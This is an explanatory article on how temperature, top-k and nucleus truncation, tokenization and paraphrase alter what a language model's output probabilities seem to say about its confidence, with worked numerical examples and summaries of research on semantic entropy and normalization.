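# How truncated sampling, tokenization and paraphrase distort what a language model's output probabilities say it believes

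## What does a language model's output distribution contain, and what would it mean to read a belief from it?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The software draws one continuation according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model also assigns probabilities to the continuations it never prints, so its probabilities seem like an obvious way to find out how sure it is of an answer. Developers use them to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a human reviewer.

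A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, but a person who asks a question wants a probability for an answer. Software often discards unlikely continuations before sampling one. The model processes text as fragments called tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. One answer can also be worded in many ways, which divides its probability among them. Correcting for these effects is partly arithmetic, but whether the corrected number represents a belief is a separate and harder question.

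### From text to next-token probabilities

The fragments are called *tokens*. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Because spaces and capitals matter, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026).

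For a given context, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a single logit can't be interpreted on its own.

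Temperature controls how strongly probability is concentrated on the leading tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of .67 at $T=1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to .87, and raising it to 2 lowers it to .51. As $T$ approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and as $T$ grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. The probabilities at $T=1$, with no tokens cut off, are the *raw distribution*. Aboulalaâ points out that drawing every token from the raw distribution is the only sampling rule that reproduces the fitted model exactly.

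*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example of such a distribution. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. These probabilities are conditional on everything before the next token. In a chatbot, this includes the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator puts before the user's words and that the user normally never sees.

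The first phase of training adjusts the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next at each point in a very large body of text. The resulting probabilities estimate how often each token follows similar contexts in similar text. Researchers call a model that has gone through only this phase a *base model*. Developers then train most models further, on instructions, human preferences or rewards, which moves probability towards responses that score well. These *post-trained* models still use the same softmax formula, but their probabilities no longer estimate frequencies in ordinary text.

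Most answers take more than one token. The *chain rule* of probability gives the probability of a whole sequence $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a context $x$:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the context and all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a model answering the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* with "Charles" and then "Darwin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Charles" has probability .80, "Darwin" has probability .95 after "Charles", and the token that ends the answer has probability .90 after "Charles Darwin". The complete answer "Charles Darwin" then has probability .80 × .95 × .90, or about .68.

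The end marker is easy to forget, but without it the product is .76, the total probability of all answers that *begin* with "Charles Darwin", including "Charles Darwin's grandfather". Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) note in *Locally Typical Sampling* that the marker is also needed for the probabilities of all finite strings to sum to one. In practice, software reports logarithms of probabilities, or *logprobs*, so that the product becomes a sum.

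A sequence's probability can't rise as it gets longer, because no factor exceeds one. A low probability for a long answer is therefore weak evidence of doubt. The most likely text under a language model can also be unrepresentative of what the model usually produces. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single outcome of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet its probability is only about 6 in 10²³.

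Nobody can inspect the whole distribution over answers, either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count. We can compute the probability of any one text or draw a sample, so any estimate of how likely a model is to give a certain *answer* has to use a sample or a list of wordings that somebody chose.

### Token sequences, strings and meanings

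The chain rule gives the probability of a token sequence, but the reader sees a string of characters and usually cares about its meaning. To get the probability of a string, we add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. To get the probability of a meaning, we then add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

Many token sequences can spell the same string, so the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, called its *marginal string probability*. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, typically produces just one of these sequences, the *canonical tokenization*, but the model can give probability to the others. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) examines texts beginning "Hello, worl" under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 98.2% of the probability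 went to the canonical sequence for "Hello, world", and about 0.002% went to a sequence that spells "Hello" with two tokens where the tokenizer uses one. The canonical sequence supplies nearly all of the string's probability in this favorable example, but it may not in others.

The split is often much larger between strings that share a meaning. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about wording, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They group strings that mean the same thing and add up the probabilities within each group. Such a group is a *meaning class*, and the sum is its *meaning-level probability*.

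The following example, which is invented and will return throughout, adapts one of theirs. Someone asks a model for the capital of France, and its raw distribution over complete answers is this:

| String | String probability | Meaning class | Meaning-level probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | .40 | Paris | .80 |
| "It's Paris" | .25 | Paris | .80 |
| "The capital is Paris" | .15 | Paris | .80 |
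| "Lyon" | .20 | Lyon | .20 |

For simplicity, we assume that no other string has any probability, that each string has only one tokenization, and that the first token determines which of the four strings follows. The most likely string has probability .40, but the meaning it expresses has probability .80, so reporting .40 as the model's confidence in Paris would understate it by half.

*Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a thesis from the 1990s, already treats the probability of a meaning as divided among the word strings that can express it. It adds that one string can express several meanings and receive probability from each, as "Paris" can mean the French capital or a town in Texas. This is why Kuhn and colleagues judge whether strings have the same meaning relative to the question. The word "Paris" asserts nothing until it answers one. Even with a question, some strings are hard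 to classify. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where "probably heads" belongs when the classes are heads and tails, and there is no obvious answer.

A single probability describes one answer. To describe how spread out a whole distribution is, researchers use its *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the four strings in the example have an entropy of 1.32, about the same as an even choice among 3.7 options. The entropy over the two meaning classes, which Kuhn and colleagues call *semantic entropy*, is 0.50, about the same as an even choice among 1.6 options. More than half of the apparent uncertainty in the example was therefore about phrasing. Swapping the labels "Paris" and "Lyon" throughout would leave both entropies unchanged,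 because neither depends on which city is the capital.

### From a probability to a belief

People who build things with language models often infer from "the model gives this token probability *q*" that "the model believes this answer to degree *q*". Dong (2025), in the Google developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and suggests accepting a classification only when that confidence passes a level such as 90%. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) proposes using them to check whether "the model believes it has sufficient retrieved context" to answer a question. Research has adopted the vocabulary of belief too. *Stream of Belief* (2026) uses the term "belief token" for an average of the model's internal representations of all tokens, weighted by their next-token probabilities.

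In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a more careful definition of a model's *credence* in a proposition, meaning how strongly the model believes it. They start with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that *p*?". Because the model might agree in other words, such as "indeed", they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting. Because it might also decline to answer, they divide that sum by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. Suppose "yes" has a probability of .50, other forms of assent .10, all forms of dissent .20 and refusals .20 (again invented numbers). The same output distribution then gives a credence of .50 under the first definition, .60 under the second and .60/.80, or .75, under the final one. They restrict the result to "revealed" belief and accept that it would fail for a model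 able to lie.

Aboulalaâ rejects outright the inference from token probability to belief, arguing that a next-token probability of .7 is "an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition". This describes a base model well but a post-trained model less well, because further training has moved its probabilities away from frequencies. Even so, the objection shows how much the inference leaves out.

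*q* depends on which distribution it comes from. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Paris" in the running example rises from .40 to .56 and that of its meaning class from .80 to .86, though the model and the question are the same. Truncation, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling, also changes these values. OpenAI notes that models that reason before they answer first generate tokens the user does not see. If this hidden text settles on Paris, the next token may well be "Paris" with probability close to 1, even if the probabilities were evenly balanced when the question arrived. To get a probability given the question alone, one would have to average over all the hidden texts the model might have produced.

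Tokenization also makes it harder to read a belief from output probabilities. The first token of an answer may contain none of the answer, like "The" in "The capital is Paris", or only part of it, like "Charles", which could begin "Charles Dickens" or "Charles Darwin". The same word can also begin with different tokens. When OpenAI asked a model to classify a headline, the two most likely first tokens were "Politics" and "Polit". These hardly represent different opinions about the headline, though counting them separately made almost no difference in this case because "Polit" had a probability of about one in nine million.

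A model's output probabilities can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the wording of the answer. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) imagines a model assessing a patient. Under one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of .45 and "immediate escalation" .15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are .20 and .40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability of saying the case is urgent stays at .60. Real models may not keep this total constant, and Dixon treats its stability as something to test.

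The last problem is that the probability that a model says something can differ from how strongly it believes it, and adding up output probabilities does not remove the difference. Wagner and Abend argue that even if a model perfectly represents the fact that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the right probability for the word "heads" depends on the task. If the model is continuing a story, the probability should match how often writers have their coins land heads, which may be too often. If the task is to predict the next toss as accurately as possible, the model should answer "heads" with probability 1. The figure .60 appears only when the question asks for the chance of heads, and then it is in the text of the answer, not the probability of a token. Even imitating human writing faithfully would not help in general. If a tenth of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that matches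 them will say so a tenth of the time, but that frequency is not an estimate of how likely the Earth is to be flat.

Their argument concerns ideal models, each perfectly fitted to one task, whereas real post-trained models are mixtures. Real models still show signs of the concentration it predicts. *Depth or Description?* (2026) used token probabilities to guide a system that gathers information, and 94.7% of the values it read from Gemma, one of Google's open models, were below .01 or above .99. In OpenAI's own demonstration, models judged whether an article on Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer two questions that it only partly covered. They gave similarly extreme probabilities, 99.14% for "False" on one question and 99.59% for "True" on the other. OpenAI comments that such confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

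Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants a probability from a model should ask it to state one. But in Dixon's tests on two models, estimates derived from the probabilities of phrases did better than the numbers the same models printed when asked for their confidence. Dixon fitted the phrase probabilities to known cases and checked them on new ones, and disclaims any access to a model's "true belief". Token probabilities can therefore still be evidence about what is true, though the coin argument does rule out reading a model's degree of belief directly from them, because a model could represent the chance of heads as .60 and still properly give the word "heads" a probability of 1.

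## What do top-k and nucleus truncation do to the probability of a whole answer?

The running example used the raw distribution, but chatbots often sample from a truncated version of it. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPT series, Gemini and Claude among the models that truncate by default or offer truncation as an option. Software truncates the distribution at each token, and the effect builds up over a whole answer, so the more likely of two answers can become the less likely one.

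### Cutting and rescaling a single step

Top-k and nucleus truncation both begin by sorting the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token. *Top-k* keeps the first *k* tokens on the list. *Nucleus* truncation, also called top-p, goes down the list adding up probabilities and stops as soon as the total reaches *p*. Both rules then set every other token's probability to zero and divide the surviving probabilities by their sum:

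$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{p(v \mid c)}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{u \in A(c)} p(u \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $A(c)$ is the set of tokens that truncation keeps, and $Z(c)$ is the *retained mass*, the total raw probability of those tokens.

In the running example, the possible first tokens are "Paris" (.40), "It's" (.25), "Lyon" (.20) and "The" (.15). Top-k with $k=2$ keeps only "Paris" and "It's". Dividing by their retained mass of .65 raises their probabilities to .62 and .38, and "Lyon" becomes impossible. Nucleus truncation with $p=0.8$ also keeps "Lyon", because the first two tokens only reach .65. The retained mass is then .85, and the three probabilities become .47, .29 and .24. Since the first token determines the whole string, under either method the probabilities of all surviving strings rise by the same factor and their order can't change.

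Nucleus truncation adapts to the shape of the distribution, but it can delete plausible tokens when one token dominates. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an example from GPT-2 large, which assigns "Trump" a probability of .96 after a document that opens with "Donald". With $p=0.95$, "Trump" fills the nucleus alone, and its probability after truncation is 1. The rule would delete a rival with a probability of .03 here, even though that is 1,500 times what each token would get from an even split over a vocabulary of 50,000. After "My name", "is" also has a probability of .96, and the rule removes "was" and "'s".

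Other rules compare each token's own probability with a threshold instead of using a running total. *Epsilon sampling*, which Hewitt and colleagues also propose, keeps every token above a fixed threshold such as .0003. That restores "was" after "My name", but it cuts too much after "The", where thousands of words are plausible and nearly all have tiny probabilities. Their *eta sampling* therefore lowers the threshold when the entropy is high. *Min-p* sets the threshold at a fraction of the top token's probability. If the fraction is 0.05, the threshold after "Donald" is .048, so min-p would also keep only "Trump". When the top token has a probability of .10, the same setting keeps everything above .005.

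Hewitt notes in a blog post, also called *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, that when the text so far works like a question, nucleus truncation can remove every token except the one that starts the correct answer, which may be what the user wants. That token then has a probability of 1, even if the model gave it a lower probability before truncation.

### From one step to a whole answer

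Truncation divides each factor in the chain rule by the retained mass at that step, so for an answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that survives every cut:

$$q(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \frac{p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{n} Z(x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}$$

Truncation usually scales up the probabilities of surviving answers by different factors, because the product in the denominator varies from answer to answer. Different answers pass through different contexts, and the rule removes more probability in some contexts than in others.

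Suppose a model generates an answer in two steps, with top-k truncation at $k=2$. The first token is X with probability .46, Y with probability .44, or something else with total probability .10. X has two possible continuations, with probabilities .60 and .40. Y has ten, one with probability .55 and nine with .05 each. At the first step, truncation keeps X and Y, for a retained mass of .90. After X, it keeps both continuations, for a retained mass of 1. After Y, it keeps the most likely continuation and one of the other nine, for a retained mass of .60.

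| Answer | Raw probability | Product of retained masses | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once, over whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then its .60 continuation | .276 | .90 | .307 | .381 |
| X, then its .40 continuation | .184 | .90 | .204 | .254 |
| Y, then its .55 continuation | .242 | .54 | .448 | .334 |
| Y, then the surviving .05 continuation | .022 | .54 | .041 | .030 |

Before truncation, the leading X answer was more probable than the leading Y answer, by .276 to .242. After truncation it is less probable, by .307 to .448. The leading Y answer gained so much because truncation removed most of its competitors. It got the larger boost because the raw distribution was less settled after Y than after X, which is odd behavior for a measure of confidence.

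The last column of the table uses *global normalization*, which deletes every answer that contains a cut token and divides the raw probabilities of the remaining answers by their total, .724 here. The ordinary method, which rescales at each step, is *local normalization*. Global normalization keeps the surviving answers in their raw proportions, so the leading X answer stays ahead. But it gives the first token a probability of .635 for X and .365 for Y, although the two were nearly level in the raw distribution, because truncation removes more of Y's continuations. Local normalization preserves the odds between surviving tokens at each step, so X and Y stay at .511 and .489. In general, a method can't preserve both these odds and the odds between surviving answers.

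Nucleus truncation distorts the probabilities less in this case. At $p=0.9$ it keeps eight of the ten continuations of Y, with a retained mass of .90, and the leading answers have probabilities of .307 for X and .299 for Y. The retained mass is always at least *p*, so no step can multiply a probability by more than $1/p$. Top-k has no comparable limit, since the top 50 tokens might hold nearly all of the probability or hardly any.

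### How large is the distortion, and does it hurt?

Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that, for some language models, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the locally and globally normalized distributions grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same text.

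Their proof uses a deliberately extreme model. It either produces one short text or starts a long one in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every step. Suppose each option has probability one half, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and $k=50$. Top-k then keeps a thousandth of the probability at each step of the long text. Local normalization multiplies what remains by a thousand at each step, so the long texts still appear half the time. Global normalization doesn't rescale at each step, so after a handful of steps the long texts have almost no probability.

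The other result is an upper limit, $T \log(1/p_{\min})$, where $T$ is the maximum length and $p_{\min}$ is the least probability mass the rule can keep at a step. For 100 tokens of nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$, the limit is about 10.5, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 38,000. For top-k with $k=50$ and the 50,432-token vocabulary used in the paper's experiments, the limit is about 692. Both figures describe only the worst case.

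To test whether the distortion does harm in practice, Gareev and colleagues generated text with local and global normalization from four Pythia models, which are small open base models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Global normalization requires a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so they approximated it by repeated comparison. They drew texts with ordinary local truncation, and each new text replaced the current one with a probability that depended on the ratio of their products of retained masses. This made texts that local normalization had boosted heavily less likely to stay. They kept the text that remained after 500 rounds and repeated the procedure 200 times for each setting.

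MAUVE rates how closely a collection of generated text resembles a collection of human text, with higher scores for a closer match. On this measure, global normalization did worse than local normalization in most settings. With the largest model at $p=0.9$, the local version scored .507 and the global version .110. At $k=50$ the scores were .288 and .038. The globally normalized samples were often copyright notices and bits of code, and they were shorter and more repetitive.

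Gareev and colleagues offer three reasons. First, long texts have low raw probabilities, so global normalization favours short ones. Second, the most probable texts under a language model are often dull or degenerate, and global normalization preserves their advantage. Third, once a model falls into a repetitive loop, the next token is almost certain, so the retained masses are close to 1 and local normalization gives the loop almost no boost while boosting its competitors. The distortion from local normalization therefore happens to counteract some of the base model's flaws.

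Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They first measured the effect on Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Starting from the word "The", they generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts for each setting and calculated the factor by which local normalization changed the relative probability of the two texts in each pair. They also included temperature, because dividing logits by a temperature also involves rescaling at every step. Each row of the table below groups settings that rescale by about the same amount on average, and the figures are the factors for the median pair.

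| Amount of rescaling | Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 18,000 ($k=5$) | 392 ($T=0.86$) | 98 ($p=0.65$) |
| Moderate | 26 ($k=50$) | 10 ($T=0.95$) | 2.6 ($p=0.88$) |
| Light | 6.6 ($k=150$) | 2.6 ($T=0.98$) | 1.4 ($p=0.95$) |

Top-k truncation at $k=50$ changed the relative odds of half of all pairs by a factor of 26 or more. The corresponding factor for nucleus truncation of similar strength was 2.6. An open-ended continuation of "The" is close to the worst case, since almost anything can follow. Kempton and Burrell expect smaller distortions from models that are more certain of the next token, and a short factual answer also has far fewer steps over which the factors can multiply.

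They argue that the distortion is harmful because it worsens the balance between quality and diversity. They measure diversity by entropy and quality by the average log-probability that the raw model gives to the text. They prove that the globally normalized distribution has the highest sum of the two among all distributions over the texts that survive truncation. Local normalization maximizes the same sum plus a third term, which is made up of the retained masses and is unrelated to quality or diversity. In tests on 15-token continuations of "The", globally normalized text had a higher raw probability at any given entropy.

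Kempton and Burrell explain in an appendix why the two sets of results are compatible. Gareev's team compared the methods at the same *k* or *p*, whereas Kempton and Burrell compared them at the same diversity. MAUVE also penalizes a lack of variety, so it doesn't measure quality alone. Kempton and Burrell suspect that the results differ mainly because of text length. In the Pythia experiments the globally normalized texts were sometimes nearly four times shorter, while theirs all had the same length.

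Their measure of quality is the raw probability, so the method closest to the raw distribution was likely to score best. Their result shows that local normalization is inefficient, provided that the raw model's probabilities are a good measure of text quality. The Pythia result suggests that, for small base models, they often aren't.

Both teams agree that local truncation changes the ratio between the raw probabilities of two surviving answers. For anyone interpreting the probabilities, this matters more than the teams' dispute over quality.

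### Different texts, similar answers

The probability of a text can change without changing the answer the text reaches. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a way to compare these two changes. Nearly all truncation rules keep the most probable tokens and differ only in how many they keep, so at any step the stricter of two such rules keeps a subset of the looser rule's tokens.

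Because the sets are nested, we can use shared random draws to generate one text under each rule. We draw a token with the looser rule and use it in both texts if the stricter rule also allows it. Otherwise, we redraw from the stricter rule's set for its text, and continue the two texts separately from then on. The chance of agreement at a step is the smaller retained mass divided by the larger. If that ratio is .99 at every step, the two texts are still identical with probability .37 after 100 tokens and .007 after 500.

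Khanbayov and Kurban call the probability that two rules produce different texts a *separation certificate*. It limits how much the choice of rule can affect the answers, since identical texts contain identical answers. If two rules produce different texts only 10% of the time, their accuracies can't differ by more than 10 percentage points.

The certificate for a whole grid of 39 settings, covering nine rules, was at least .998 in every case across six open models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, so it ruled out almost nothing. The grid includes extreme settings. On seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the strictest setting at each step kept a single token 99.3% of the time, while the loosest removed nothing. Settings of the same rule can be much closer together, and some pairs of top-k settings had certificates as low as .10.

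Khanbayov and Kurban measured much smaller differences in accuracy. For eight pairs of settings, they ran a small Qwen3 model five times on each of 200 school mathematics problems, and no accuracy gap exceeded 2.4% of its certificate. Top-k with $k=10$ and nucleus truncation with $p=0.70$ produced different texts with probability .992, but their accuracies differed by only 2.3 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. In one example, min-p and nucleus truncation diverged at the ninth token, but both solutions reached the correct answer of 160.

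The text can thus differ almost every time while the answers barely change, because many different solutions end in the same number. Part of this contrast is an artifact of the generations running to the length limit, since some texts may have diverged only after giving the answer. Accuracy is also an average over questions, so it could stay the same if truncation raised the probability of the right answer on some questions and lowered it on others. The experiment is reassuring for someone choosing a sampling rule for mathematics problems, but it doesn't show that the truncated probability of a particular answer can safely replace the raw one.

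### Is the tail only noise?

The defense of truncation is that the raw distribution contains errors that deserve to go. Hewitt and colleagues model it as a mixture:

$$p(v \mid c) = \lambda_c\, p^*(v \mid c) + (1-\lambda_c)\, u(v \mid c)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of the language, $u$ is a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda_c$ is close to 1. They call the even part *smoothing*. It arises because the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training favors putting a little probability on every token that could come next.

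A little smoothing does more damage in a long text than in a short one. If smoothing makes up 1% of the distribution at every step, the chance that at least one token comes from it is about 5% in a five-token answer and 63% in a 100-token text. One stray token can spoil what follows, because the model must then continue a text unlike anything in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that counts which word follows each sequence of four words. After they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, its output became nonsense soon after the first stray word.

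Under this account, local normalization can also correct the model's probabilities. If truncation removed all of the smoothing and nothing else, the retained mass at each step would be about $\lambda_c$, and dividing by it would recover the true distribution. Global normalization would then give too little probability to answers that pass through heavily smoothed contexts. Whether local rescaling distorts or corrects therefore depends on what the rule cuts. In the invented case above, top-k removed eight continuations with probabilities of .05 each, which is thousands of times more than smoothing spread evenly over a large vocabulary could explain.

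*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves when a probability threshold will remove every token whose true probability is zero. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of any token's true probability by more than $\delta$. It then gives each token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. Since probabilities sum to one, it cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than $1-e^{-\delta}$. Any token with a model probability above $1-e^{-\delta}$ must therefore have a true probability greater than zero.

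For a threshold of .0009, which is typical of epsilon sampling, the theorem requires that the model never underestimate any token by more than about 0.09% of its true probability, which is too much to expect of a real model. The guarantee also covers only the tokens that the rule keeps. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a threshold necessarily discards some good tokens, and that if a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. They add that it isn't entirely clear what the "true distribution" of a natural language is, and use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

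Evidence from real text suggests that the tail holds much more than noise. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written stories, encyclopedia articles and news reports through five open models and counted how often truncation would have removed the token the writer chose. This happened for about 18% of tokens at $k=10$ and about 8% at $k=50$ or $p=0.9$. These shares closely match the average probability that each rule discards, which at $k=10$ is also about 18%. Writers therefore choose from the tail about as often as the models predict, whereas they would almost never do so if the tail were pure smoothing. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, however, that a match on average doesn't show that the individual probabilities are right.

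Some evidence, however, fits the smoothing account. In a *cloze* test, people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that models gave a probability of only about .25 to words that three out of four people supplied, and that models spread their probability more evenly than people do. But a cloze test records the first word that comes to mind, and writers often choose another, so a model that predicts writing well could seem to spread its probability too evenly when compared with cloze answers.

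In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of whether a cutoff can separate good tokens from bad. They forced a model to use each candidate token in turn, let it complete the text in the most likely way, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. In a story-writing task, unacceptable tokens appeared near the top of the probability ranking, and acceptable ones still appeared tens of thousands of places further down. Larger models did only slightly better. The researchers also prove that the losses compound when good and bad tokens are mixed at many steps. If keeping the text acceptable means excluding a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the good texts can still be generated.

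The smoothing argument may also apply less to current chatbots than to the GPT-2 models that inspired it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of models' generated text with how well the models predict human text. Like truncation, training on instructions lowered entropy and made the models worse at predicting human text, and in the largest models the entropy was already too low. Cutting the tail of such a distribution concentrates it further.

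### Which distribution is the model's view?

The truncated distribution is the right one for predicting what a particular chatbot will print, provided that it uses the chatbot's exact settings. We have much less reason to treat it as the model's view because, as with temperature, changing the setting changes the probability without changing the model. "Trump" after "Donald" has a probability of 1 at $p=0.95$, but at $p=0.97$ the nucleus must include other tokens, so the probability falls to 0.99 or less.

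Even the rescaling involves a choice. Noarov and colleagues show that dividing the kept probabilities by their sum gives the *k*-token distribution closest to the raw one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Other measures lead to other rescalings, some of which give more probability to the leading tokens and some of which spread it more evenly. Several of these alternatives performed about as well as ordinary top-k in their experiments, and nothing in the model determines which of the resulting numbers is its confidence.

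The smoothing argument is a good reason to distrust very small raw probabilities, since a raw .00001 for a strange answer may come entirely from smoothing. But the argument justifies only a modest correction to the leading answers. If smoothing made up 1% of the probability at each step, removing it would leave the leading X answer in the invented case ahead and raise the leading Y answer from .242 to about .247, whereas top-k raised that Y answer to .448.

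The raw distribution is therefore the better starting point, though it still has to pass the other tests of whether it reflects a belief. If an answer survived truncation, multiplying its truncated probability by the recorded retained masses gives its raw probability (.448 × .90 × .60 = .242). This doesn't work for an answer that truncation removed, because its recorded probability is zero.

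## What is lost when uncertainty is estimated from truncated samples or partial log-probabilities?

Researchers often estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ. If the software truncates the distribution before each draw, some answers can never appear. The estimate then describes the truncated distribution, and it can indicate complete certainty even when the raw distribution gives some probability to other answers. Whether researchers can correct the estimate afterwards depends on which numbers the software saved.

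### Truncation and small samples

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and its raw probabilities for the three possible answers are .91, .06 and .03 (invented numbers). The entropy is 0.36 nats (using natural logarithms). Nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$ keeps only the first answer, because its probability already exceeds .9. After truncation, that answer has probability 1 and the entropy is 0.

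| Distribution | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | .91 | .06 | .03 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | .986 | .011 | .003 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus truncation at $p=0.95$ | .938 | .062 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small samples can also miss unlikely answers, even without truncation. Ten draws from the raw distribution miss the .06 answer 54% of the time and the .03 answer 74% of the time. In 39% of cases, all ten draws give the leading answer, so the entropy computed from the frequencies is zero. The estimate from ten draws averages about 0.26 nats, compared with 0.36 for the raw distribution.

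More sampling fixes this second problem. With 100 draws, the average estimate rises to about 0.35, and the chance of missing the answer with probability 0.06 falls to 0.2%. With truncation at $p=0.9$, the estimate stays at zero no matter how many samples are drawn. Someone who sees ten identical answers can't tell from the answers alone which of the two problems produced them.

Truncation can only lower the entropy of a single token's distribution or leave it unchanged, but it can raise or lower the semantic entropy, which is computed over whole answers grouped by meaning. No general correction factor can therefore undo its effect on semantic entropy. In the running example about the capital of France, top-k truncation with $k=2$ removes "Lyon", and the semantic entropy drops from 0.50 to 0. Nucleus truncation at $p=0.8$ keeps "Lyon" and removes "The capital is Paris" instead. The entropy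 over strings then falls from 1.32 to 1.06, but the semantic entropy *rises* from 0.50 to 0.55 because only the Paris group has lost a wording.

### The settings behind published estimates

The best-known results on uncertainty from repeated sampling come from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They drew ten answers to each question and used the semantic entropy to predict which of the model's answers were wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of .790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with .691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores .5.

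AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a sampling rule halved every entropy, the AUROC would stay the same, so an AUROC of .790 is no evidence that the entropies are the right size. Truncation could still change the AUROC by creating ties. Under nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$, a question whose leading one-token answer has a probability of .91 ties with one whose leading answer has a probability of .999, because both get an entropy of zero. The effect on AUROC depends on how many of a model's errors fall among questions where one answer dominates.

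The samples were even smaller for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers per question. An answer that has a probability of .20 will be missing from three samples about half the time. Averaging over several questions per claim, as they did, partly compensates for this, but it can't recover an answer that truncation always excludes.

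Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions from eleven specialties. They drew ten answers to each question, using a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$, and computed the entropy over the options the model chose. They picked these sampling settings after reviewing common recommendations, to approximate how people use language models in practice.

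Sampling with a lowered temperature and truncation is a reasonable way to predict how a deployed system will behave, but it understates the uncertainty in the model's own distribution. In the invented example, the temperature lowers the entropy from 0.36 to 0.08, and truncation then reduces it to zero.

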